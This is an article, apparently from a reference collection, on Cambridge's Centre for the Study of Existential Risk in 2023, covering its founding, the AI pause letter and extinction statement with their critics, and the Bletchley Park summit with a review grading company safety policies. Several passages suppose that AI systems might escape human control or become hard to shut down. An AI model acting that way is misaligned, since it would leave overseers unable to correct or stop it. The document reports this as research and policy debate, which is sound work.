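# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2023: generative AI and reorganization

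## What was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when the generative AI surge began?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge University research centre. Its staff study how humanity might die out, or civilization collapse, and what governments, companies and scientists could do to prevent it. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Price was the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had been president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn was a software engineer who had helped found Skype. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) became widely discussed. By then CSER had about 25 to 30 people, and AI was one of four broad subjects they worked on.

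CSER's *About us* gives the centre's aim as reducing the risk of human extinction or civilizational collapse, which is what the centre usually means by existential risk. Some of its people have used narrower definitions. In *My Route to Existential Risk*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) wrote that the founders meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault". That excludes volcanoes, which CSER later hired people to study. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre for much of its first decade, told Richard Sergay in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that the term covered threats that might wipe humanity out or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. A nuclear war from which the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries would be a collapse, but it would not meet that definition because the damage would not be permanent. The looser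 wording about extinction or collapse best fits what the staff have studied.

### From an announcement to a research centre

Price came to the subject through Tallinn, whom he met by chance. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he expected an accident with AI to kill him before heart disease or cancer could. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project, Price was impressed that someone so firmly based in the industry took the danger seriously. Rees had already written a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century* (2003), and worried mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could bring the two men and their circles together, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College. The university made the plan public on 25 November 2012 (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*).

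The announcement mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but most of it concerned artificial intelligence. Price and Tallinn argued that biology had already produced intelligence in a space the size of a skull, so the complexity it requires must have a limit. The power of computer chips was doubling every two years, and they thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that limit. Once computers could write programs as well as people can, they might develop their own technology, leading to the "intelligence explosion" that the Cambridge-trained mathematician Jack Good described in 1965. Price did not suppose that such machines would hate anyone, but he pointed out that gorillas are going extinct because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans.

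The weak step in the argument is the one from hardware to ability, since engineers could build a computer as complex as a brain and still not know how to make it think. Neither man claimed to know when this would happen, or that it certainly would, and their practical conclusion did not depend on a machine takeover being likely. Price argued that nobody could rule the danger out, that scholars avoided the topic because it sounded like science fiction, and that this avoidance was itself dangerous. Cambridge could lend the subject some respectability.

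The founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, which a member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group with similar concerns, wrote the following year. Tallinn provided the seed money. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, agreed to host the project, and FHI joined in its first large grant application, to the European Research Council. Stephen Hawking was among the academics who signed up as advisers.

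Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a doctorate in genome evolution, led this work as founding executive director from 2013 to 2015, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, which is presumably why a later CSER job advertisement gives 2015 as the year it was established. Within a year the team grew from one researcher to eight. In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the money would run out in September 2018 unless new grants came in. He added that the first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, and that he expected to hire more scientists and technologists later.

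### Pathogens, climate and volcanoes

In April 2022 Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher at CSER, sorted the centre's research into four clusters: AI, biological risk, environmental collapse, and the study of existential risk itself, including its methods and ethics. *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* appeared on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good.

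On biology, teams led by Luke Kemp ran horizon scans, in which experts identify emerging problems before they become urgent. One covered bioengineering, and another contributed to a World Health Organization report on technologies with both civilian and harmful uses. Lalitha Sundaram studied how amateur biology laboratories regulate themselves. On the environment, Ellen Quigley advised Cambridge's chief financial officer on divesting the university's endowment. Lara Mani and two co-authors argued in 2021 that even a moderate volcanic eruption near submarine cables or major shipping lanes could cause a global catastrophe.

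CSER's researchers also examined their own field critically. In a paper summarized by CSER (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox found that researchers on existential risk often repeat estimates of the chance of human extinction that rest on poorly applied methods, even when better estimates exist. Another group built a continually updated bibliography of the field, for which 51 volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts in ten months.

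It is hard to judge how much of this changed anything outside universities. CSER says that workshops it helped to organize at the Vatican contributed to the papal encyclical on climate change, and Maas listed contributions to United Nations, European and British policy processes. He conceded that one can rarely trace a policy to a single intervention. A reader of his post had the impression, unsupported by measurement, that some parts of CSER were fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight", with a gap of more than a hundredfold between the best work and the worst. Maas replied that he had no settled ranking, and that the AI work might look stronger in his account because he knew it best. He added that large academic funders often pay for research on one particular risk, which helps to explain how a small centre came to cover so many.

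### Work on AI before ChatGPT

AI was one of CSER's concerns from the start. In 2015 CSER helped to organize a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in which thousands of researchers backed work on safe and beneficial AI. In 2018 CSER staff and partners including FHI published a report on how criminals, governments and others might use AI maliciously. Both came well before the public could use chatbots for everyday writing, and both dealt partly with harms that AI could cause without being superhuman.

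Much of the work that followed was about governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might keep AI development in check. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation between AI laboratories and worked out how the companies could structure them without breaking competition law. One was OpenAI's promise to assist a rival under certain conditions. Peter Cihon, Kemp and Maas asked whether one central treaty body would govern advanced AI better than a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and set out six trade-offs on which the answer depends. Shahar Avin studied the risks of using machine learning in and around nuclear weapons systems. CSER's researchers and their collaborators also ran a role-playing game, *Intelligence Rising*, with AI laboratories and government departments. Its players make decisions about research and strategy as AI capabilities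 advance.

When the British government published its National AI Strategy in 2021, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued a joint comment praising it for recognizing the longer-term challenges of AI. They also pressed the government to use the coming Spending Review to fund its commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring AI progress, safety research and computing capacity for academics. Maas noted that the strategy also mentioned the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that is not aligned with human aims. By his account, researchers on existential risk were often meeting British policymakers, up to Cabinet level, by early 2022.

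### Two centres and one programme

Much of this work also carries the name of a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). CSER announced in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had granted £10 million for a new centre to study the opportunities and challenges of AI. People at CSER and CRASSH had developed the proposal, but CFI was to be a separate institution. It opened in October 2016 with Price as its director and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* that CFI would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and set it in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons. In his 2016 update he called CFI a side project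 that CSER had "spun off".

Not all the AI researchers went to CFI in the split. When CSER reorganized its management around the turn of 2020, Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which works on the long-term impacts, safety and governance of AI. On the programme's website, its members describe it as a collaboration between the two centres, and the Centre for Science and Policy also calls it a joint programme. CFI's page *AI: Futures and responsibility* presents it as one of CFI's own research programmes, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as director.

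Some researchers are therefore listed under both centres. Maas wrote in 2022 that he belonged to the programme's team "at CSER", and CFI lists him as an associate fellow. CSER recruited the computer scientist John Burden in 2020 for a project on types of AI and their risks, and CFI now names him as a co-director of the programme. The Centre for Science and Policy lists Ó hÉigeartaigh under CSER, while the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh* gives his department as CFI. If one newspaper attributes a remark of his to CSER and another attributes it to CFI, both may be right. Adding up the two centres' AI publications would also count some work twice.

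### The position in early 2023

There is no exact count of CSER's staff when ChatGPT appeared. CSER (2021) reported about 30 staff in May 2021, and Maas counted 28 people in April 2022. Three months later, CSER (2022) advertised for a director to lead 25 researchers. The last figure may leave out administrators, so the centre was not necessarily shrinking.

CSER's money came mostly from trusts and philanthropists. Its *Fundraising Success* announced a grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024, which private donors and foundations matched. It also thanked other supporters, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, some of which had a particular interest in the environment or AI. Another funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that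 campaigns on risks from powerful technologies and that published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Its support paid for a full five-year director's post at CSER, according to its *University of Cambridge* (2023), a notice of a $1 million grant.

That post was still vacant in early 2023. In the earlier reorganization, Catherine Rhodes had become executive director and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-director. Ó hÉigeartaigh then served as acting director from 2021. CSER called him its interim director in May 2023, when it announced that the historian Matthew Connelly would take over in July. During the first months of the surge, he therefore led both the centre's main AI programme and the centre as a whole, including its work on other risks such as volcanoes.

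CSER (2022) reported particular media interest in its researchers' work on volcanoes, catastrophic climate change and the war in Ukraine between April and August 2022. In the same months, its researchers also published on AI, covering military AI, cooperation between machine-learning systems and the safety of machine learning in clinics. According to the Future of Life Institute, the centre produced 24 publications in 2022, and the two that the institute singled out were about extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.

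ChatGPT soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after the chatbot. Until then, politicians and reporters had encountered the case for AI risk mainly as a forecast. Now they could test a system themselves and see a better one arrive within months. They could also see the faults OpenAI had acknowledged at ChatGPT's release, when it said the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show bias.

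CSER's news list reflected the change within weeks. Four of the twelve items posted between 20 February and 11 May 2023 were plainly about AI, all from the second half of March or just before it. They were responses to the government's review of computing capacity and its white paper on AI regulation, a comment on the pause letter, and press coverage of experts on weapons of mass destruction who had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave. The other items included Mani's trip to a conference on defending the planet against asteroids and a report on the global governance of catastrophic risks.

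The centre's book was equally broad. *The Era of Global Risk* (Rees, Richards and colleagues, 2023), published in August, introduces the field. Open Book Publishers describes it as a collection of 11 commissioned essays. SJ Beard and the other editors cover environmental breakdown, global natural disasters, nuclear threats and novel technologies, including AI. Catherine Richards did her editing while working at CSER between 2020 and 2022, so the plan of the book probably predates ChatGPT.

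## What did people at the centre sign about AI and extinction, and what did critics say?

In the spring of 2023, several people linked to CSER signed two public appeals about AI as individuals. The first, in March, was an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The second, at the end of May, was a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. Other academics soon objected that the May sentence was vague, distracted from harms AI was already causing, and suited the companies.

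### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should include all the important developers, and outsiders should be able to verify it. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would oversee. Other AI development could continue.

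Extinction was only one of the institute's concerns. It also asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, build minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, or let machines fill their information channels with propaganda. It called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

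A repost of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on Google Groups preserves an early list of signatures. Four people on it named CSER among their affiliations: Tallinn, Ó hÉigeartaigh, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia. The list also includes Price, as an emeritus professor at Cambridge. Both this list and a blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), give Ó hÉigeartaigh's title as executive director of CSER, but the centre was calling him its interim director that spring.

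Early copies of the list may include people who never signed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that someone had shared the letter on social media too soon, and that malicious users had then added false names. By 31 March it was vouching for the names at the top of the list. Other sources support two of the CSER names. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* links to a BBC interview in which Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed why he had signed, and The World's *More than 1000 researchers and tech leaders call for moratorium on AI* (2024) introduces its interviewee, Burden, as a signatory. There is less evidence for Price and Hernández-Orallo, although both also signed the May statement, whose publisher checked signatories' identities.

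CSER presented these interviews, and another that Shahar Avin gave to the BBC World Service, as responses by its researchers, and took no position of its own on the letter. Signing did not imply full agreement, since the institute acknowledged that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text. Tallinn had helped to found both organizations, and the institute gave CSER the money for its new director's post. These ties do not show that anyone signed as a favour, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been working on the subject for a decade, but they make the signatures less independent than those of people with no connection to the institute.

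The laboratories did not stop, and six months later Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had instead adopted the technology faster.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no deadline, proposed law or instruction to any company.

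A person who thought a pause was unworkable or harmful could therefore sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did, although a pause would have halted their companies' training runs. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety later wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that it had wanted to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training.

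The Center for AI Safety wrote above the signatures that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped a short statement would make this easier. It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people who took these risks seriously would know how many others did, and would know that everyone else could see this too. A researcher who worries in private but expects colleagues to think him a crank has a reason to keep quiet, and that reason becomes much weaker if hundreds of colleagues sign in public on the same day.

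David Krueger, an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge when he signed the statement, later told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Price had made a similar complaint when he and his co-founders announced CSER in 2012. The statement's lack of detail was useful for making the topic easier to discuss, because each added proposal would have reduced the number of signatures.

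An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from 31 May already lists Price, Rees, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh as signatories. The first three founded CSER, but none of them signed as a founder. Rees is listed as a professor of physics at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still CSER's interim director but signed under his other post. Hernández-Orallo, who had named CSER in March, also left it out.

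| Signatory | Affiliation on the pause letter | Affiliation on the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director, CSER | Director, AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge |
| Huw Price | Emeritus Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, Cambridge | Distinguished emeritus professor, Bonn |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype; CSER; Future of Life Institute | Co-founder of Skype |
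| José Hernández-Orallo | Technical University of Valencia; CFI; CSER | Technical University of Valencia |

They may have wanted to avoid appearing to speak for colleagues who worked on volcanoes or pathogens, or the difference may reflect only how each organizer collected names. The signatures were personal and do not commit the centre. One signatory, Ed Leon Klinger, did name CSER, giving his affiliation as "CEO, Flock, CSER" on an October 2024 version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The page shows only part of the list until a visitor expands it, so a name missing from a copy is not evidence that the person refused to sign.

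Staff at the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This makes the May list more reliable than the early copies of the March list.

### Extinction by what route?

The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected comments from ten academics in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Several of them partly agreed with the signatories. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought people should discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but considered human misuse of AI a higher priority. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought artificial general intelligence was not imminent, but wanted to start planning for much more powerful systems immediately.

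Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, complained that the signatories had not described any scenario in which eight billion people die. He pointed out that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not kill everyone. When US senators twice asked Altman for his worst case, he spoke only of significant harm to the world. Cristianini thought that whoever wrote the statement had a duty to be more specific.

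He was right that the statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. Governments know roughly how a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people, so they know to watch laboratories and missiles, but they could not learn from the statement what to watch for with AI. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at Surrey, took the signatories to be warning mostly about people misusing AI, for example to develop chemical weapons, and found this more realistic than a machine takeover, though the statement mentions neither.

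Other people had proposed ways that AI could lead to extinction. The best known is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines that design better machines might escape human control, but this does not explain why anyone would die. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety research from Open Book Publishers, quotes Good and describes the 20th-century arguments as speculative. It also quotes a defence of conjecture, which holds that guesses are useful to research and do no harm, provided that people can tell them from proved facts. The extinction statement did not help its readers make that distinction.

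Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more concrete in an email to CBS that Dan Bova reported in Entrepreneur. He mentioned biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics, dangerous misinformation on a global scale, and growing dependence on AI, which would make the systems hard to shut down. Of these, only the weapons could directly cause mass death. The other two would more plausibly worsen some other catastrophe or make it harder to stop. His email partly answers Cristianini, but it came from the statement's publisher. The CSER signatories do not appear to have answered him, even though the centre had people working on engineered pathogens.

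Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, put the burden of proof on the doubters. He compared advanced AI to many superintelligent aliens with internet access, and argued that it is prudent to treat them as a threat if nobody can prove that they couldn't find a way to eliminate humanity. Price had reasoned similarly in 2012. This argument justifies studying a danger, but it isn't enough by itself to rank AI with nuclear war. Nobody can prove that a great many other disasters are impossible, so comparing them requires some estimate of how likely they are.

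### Present harms

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, denied that AI posed an existential threat or that there was any evidence of one. Police forces, courts, employers and airports were already using systems that researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. He wanted those systems regulated, and thought that looking for risks that might never exist drew attention away from them. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was more worried about the erosion of democracy, a problem she suspected some chief executives did not want to face. She thought people were more likely to do serious damage by relying on stupid AI than to die out because of clever AI.

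Sharkey made two separate claims, and the second could be true even if the first were false. Ministers and newspapers have limited time, so a real but distant danger could still draw attention away from a present one. Neither he nor Véliz offered evidence in these short comments that talk of extinction had reduced anyone's interest in biased software in 2023. Such talk could also have increased that interest, since a government that sets up an AI regulator to address extinction risk can also use it to address bias.

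The Center for AI Safety had partly anticipated the objection. In its press release, it accepted that people must address the harms AI was already causing, and Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation among them. The best evidence from 2023 of the CSER signatories' views on present harms is a letter that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden had signed in March. It called for liability for harm from AI and for work to make existing systems more accurate and transparent, both of which could have helped Sharkey. Ó hÉigeartaigh also commented on present harms that autumn, around the Bletchley summit. None of the CSER signatories seems to have replied to Sharkey or Véliz directly.

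### Who gained?

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the warnings a distraction technique that helped the technology companies. She argued that when people come to see AI itself as the danger, they stop holding the people who design and sell it to account, and that this was happening just as governments were drafting rules. Thomas, who took the risk of extinction seriously, was also suspicious, because technology leaders rarely ask for more regulation of their own business. He advised listeners to be alert for "anti-competitive special pleading", since large firms can often afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller rivals out.

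This objection applied more strongly to the extinction statement than to the pause letter. A company that complied with the letter would have had to stop training its next model, whereas a chief executive could sign the statement and keep training. However, the statement proposed no regulation, so signing it did not mean supporting rules that favoured large firms.

Haydn Belfield, who had studied cooperation between AI laboratories at CSER, answered a critic on Twitter with a chart showing that most of the signatories were academics. They had no AI company to protect, so the commercial motive does not explain why they signed. But Aitken's complaint was mainly about the effect of the warnings, and academics who own no shares in a company can still help it shift attention to another subject.

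Critics of the field included a CSER researcher. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", whose followers define such a risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value. They say this definition doesn't represent what most people care about. They also call the approach undemocratic because it fits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. The first criticism hardly applies to the extinction statement, since people can object to everyone dying without a theory of future value. The second is harder to dismiss, because people building AI systems are near the top of the list of signatories.

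The signatories remained concerned after the publicity faded. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Price, Tallinn, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh among the initial signatories of a 2025 appeal for limits that AI must not cross. The initial names also include Andrew Rogoyski of Surrey, who in the 2023 round-up had worried more about an economic shock than about a superintelligent machine.

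## What part did the centre's researchers play around the Bletchley Park summit?

Five months after the extinction statement, the British government brought ministers, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. CSER doesn't appear to have had an official place at the summit, but people linked to it did related work. David Krueger, a research affiliate of the centre, worked for the government team that gave the opening demonstrations. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to grade the companies' safety policies in the few days before the summit.

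### The summit and its guests

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 and dealt with frontier AI, the UK government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. According to the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 representatives attended. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers had a particularly strong responsibility for making it safe, but they set no rules for those developers.

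On the second day, governments and companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. Countries also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its own testing. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, wrote that the companies' promise was light on detail.

One of the eight roundtables on the summit's first day discussed losing control of AI. Its chair's summary, included in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* contains much the same sentence. Officials had consulted more than 50 experts for that paper between April and September, so the roundtable's conclusion was probably not independent.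 The paper adds that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The roundtable summary also suggests that a pause in some parts of frontier development might be suitable, although the student magazine The Oxford Scientist reported in *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* that nobody was discussing a moratorium.

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attending organizations, is dated the day before the summit. It names 46 academic and civil-society bodies, but neither CSER nor the University of Cambridge is among them. The list includes the University of Oxford and two of its departments, the Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. It also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The organizers were evidently willing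 to invite people who worried about extinction, so CSER's subject alone doesn't explain its absence.

The list does not name individuals, so somebody from CSER could have attended under another affiliation, but there seems to be no public record of it. None of the eight roundtable chairs came from Cambridge. The UK Government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper thanks eight experts for reviewing it, and none of them is a CSER researcher. Officials and their partners also held 24 events before the summit, with hosts including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. CSER staff may have gone to some of them, but the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of these events does not list the participants.

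### Inside the Taskforce and next door to the summit

Krueger had the clearest official role. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the government had set up to examine the most advanced models, announced that he would help plan its research before the summit. The announcement named his Cambridge machine-learning laboratory but didn't mention CSER. By 1 November he was calling himself a research director at the Taskforce, in an interview for ai@cam's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), which also gives his CSER affiliation. The centre can claim a connection to this work, but he was not on its staff and the government had not recruited him through it.

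In the interview he argued that the science of evaluating frontier AI was immature. A model might seem safe until somebody found a new way of prompting it, trained it further on new data, or connected it to other tools. Developers mostly ran the tests themselves, which he compared to marking their own homework. He wanted government involvement and basic research into what the test results mean.

Tallinn's part was less official. On the afternoon before the summit, two groups concerned with AI risk, the Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture, held a public meeting at Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park. London Futurists' announcement, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, lists Tallinn "from CSER" on a panel with a journalist, a Dutch official and several campaigners. It shows only who was due to speak, so it is weaker evidence than a recording or a report of what he said.

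Haydn Belfield also advised the British government at some point during his six years at CSER, according to ai@cam's *Haydn Belfield*. The profile doesn't connect that advice with the summit.

### Grading the companies

The government published the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on Friday 27 October. It contained 42 practices in nine categories. The first was responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance how much danger from a model it would accept and what safeguards it would need at each level. If those safeguards are not ready in time, it should be prepared to pause. The other categories were:

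- testing models for dangerous abilities
- reporting and sharing information
- security, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work)
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checks on training data

At the government's request, leading companies published their safety policies on the same day. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of those policies with the 42 practices. The government's summary of the summit includes a seventh company, Inflection, which the review left out.

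Fifteen people took part, nine named authors and six anonymous scorers. They included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, a forecaster and a specialist in the security of language models. For each practice, a policy earned 2 points for meeting the standard, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for failing. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The group converted totals out of 84 to percentages and gave letter grades from A (90% or more) to F (below 50%). They worked fast, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was already citing the analysis on 1 November.

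| Company | Score | Approximate points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Scaling policy still unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and sharing information |
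| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights, and misuse |

None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their training data and sharing the findings of their own data audits. None met the practice of preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly or return to an earlier version, and none did particularly well at sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

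The review states that no company was "meeting more than 82% of best practices", but the 82% is Anthropic's share of the available points. Each of the 42 practices earns two points if fully met and one if scored "maybe", and Anthropic's score corresponds to about 69 points. It fully met at most 34 practices, with one "maybe" and seven failed, and at least 27, with 15 scored "maybe" and none failed. (The minimum rises to 29 if Anthropic scored 0 on the two practices that no company met.) It therefore fully met between 64% and 81% of the practices, and only the spreadsheet of individual scores can narrow that range.

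Small differences in the table also mean very little. OpenAI finished about one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one scorer changing a "fails" to a "maybe" would have closed the gap. Microsoft and OpenAI also lost points over the same missing document. The gap of nearly 30 points between Anthropic and Meta is much harder to explain by close calls in the scoring.

Even so, the reviewers graded what companies had written, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its written account. Anthropic seems to have thought that the government's questions about data concerned only its users' data, so it didn't describe any audits of its training data. It would have lost the same points whether or not it carried out such audits. A company could also score well by describing safeguards that it later neglected. The reviewers called for more detailed analyses and put their spreadsheet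 online so that readers could try different scores.

They were also stricter than the government, because they called all 42 practices best practice and so made any omission a shortcoming. Officials had offered the practices as a "potential menu" and did not require any particular combination. They thought companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them, and warned that some might turn out to be technically infeasible or undesirable.

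This matters most for Meta, which released models for anyone to download. A developer that does this can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so it can't follow many of the practices against misuse. Supporters of open models will think the test was unfair to Meta, while people who think dangerous models should stay on a company's own servers will think the low mark was right, because this loss of control is what worries them. The scoring can't settle that disagreement, and the reviewers acknowledged that the debate was emotive.

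CFI published the review, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment about it appeared on CSER's website. He signed the comment as director of the joint AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. The Oxford Scientist credited the review to CFI and introduced Ó hÉigeartaigh as a member of CSER.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's verdict on the Declaration

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published on the summit's first day, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the agreement an important step forward. He was heartened that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had signed it, and took this as a sign of more room for agreement than people often supposed. He thought the real test would be whether they cooperated on concrete rules. He hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would decide which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

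He was less confident about the tests governments were relying on. He wrote that it is exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of a system that can take many kinds of action in an open-ended environment, and that researchers had not yet properly defined some key parts of the alignment problem. He asked governments and companies to fund academics and civil-society groups that could improve the methods. Krueger, who worked in the same small field at the same university, made much the same complaint that day.

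Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The AI Summit was a promising start*, an article for the University of Cambridge. He cited the rapid review and concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation". He argued that regulators should have the expertise and power to step in at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines, instead of only approving finished products.

The comparison with medicines exposes a difficulty in his position. A drug regulator can refuse a drug because trials provide evidence about whether it works and what harm it does. If tests for AI are as immature as he thought, an AI regulator would often lack that evidence, and its decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. Some people at Bletchley suggested treating models as dangerous until their makers proved them safe. Weak tests would delay releases under that rule and let models through without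 it. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't choose between these approaches in either piece, but his request for research money makes sense under both.

He also thought the summit should have included more countries. He considered China's presence crucial and described its rules for generative AI as among the most robust in the world, but most countries had not been there. He warned against a world in which a club of wealthy countries does AI "while everyone else has AI done to them". In both pieces, he wrote that attention to frontier risks must not distract from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Critics had raised the same concern in May, when they accused signatories of the extinction statement of creating such a distraction. He did not name the critics or concede that the statement had done any harm.

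Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture at King's College London, was harsher. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), she pointed out that the Declaration reminded companies of their responsibility but gave them no framework to follow. She found it astonishing that Britain was leaving this work to businesses while the United States, China and the European Union wrote national rules. Sunak had said it was hard to regulate something you don't fully understand. Bunz replied that the British state was already using AI in policing, welfare and social housing, often with little transparency, and proposed a public register of such systems.

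Bunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that company promises were not enough. They differed mostly over whether to start with systems officials were already using on citizens, as Bunz did, or with the next generation of models, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did. Ministers could have acted on both. Bunz also predicted that other countries' frameworks would end up applying in Britain if it had no approach of its own.

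### What became of his demands

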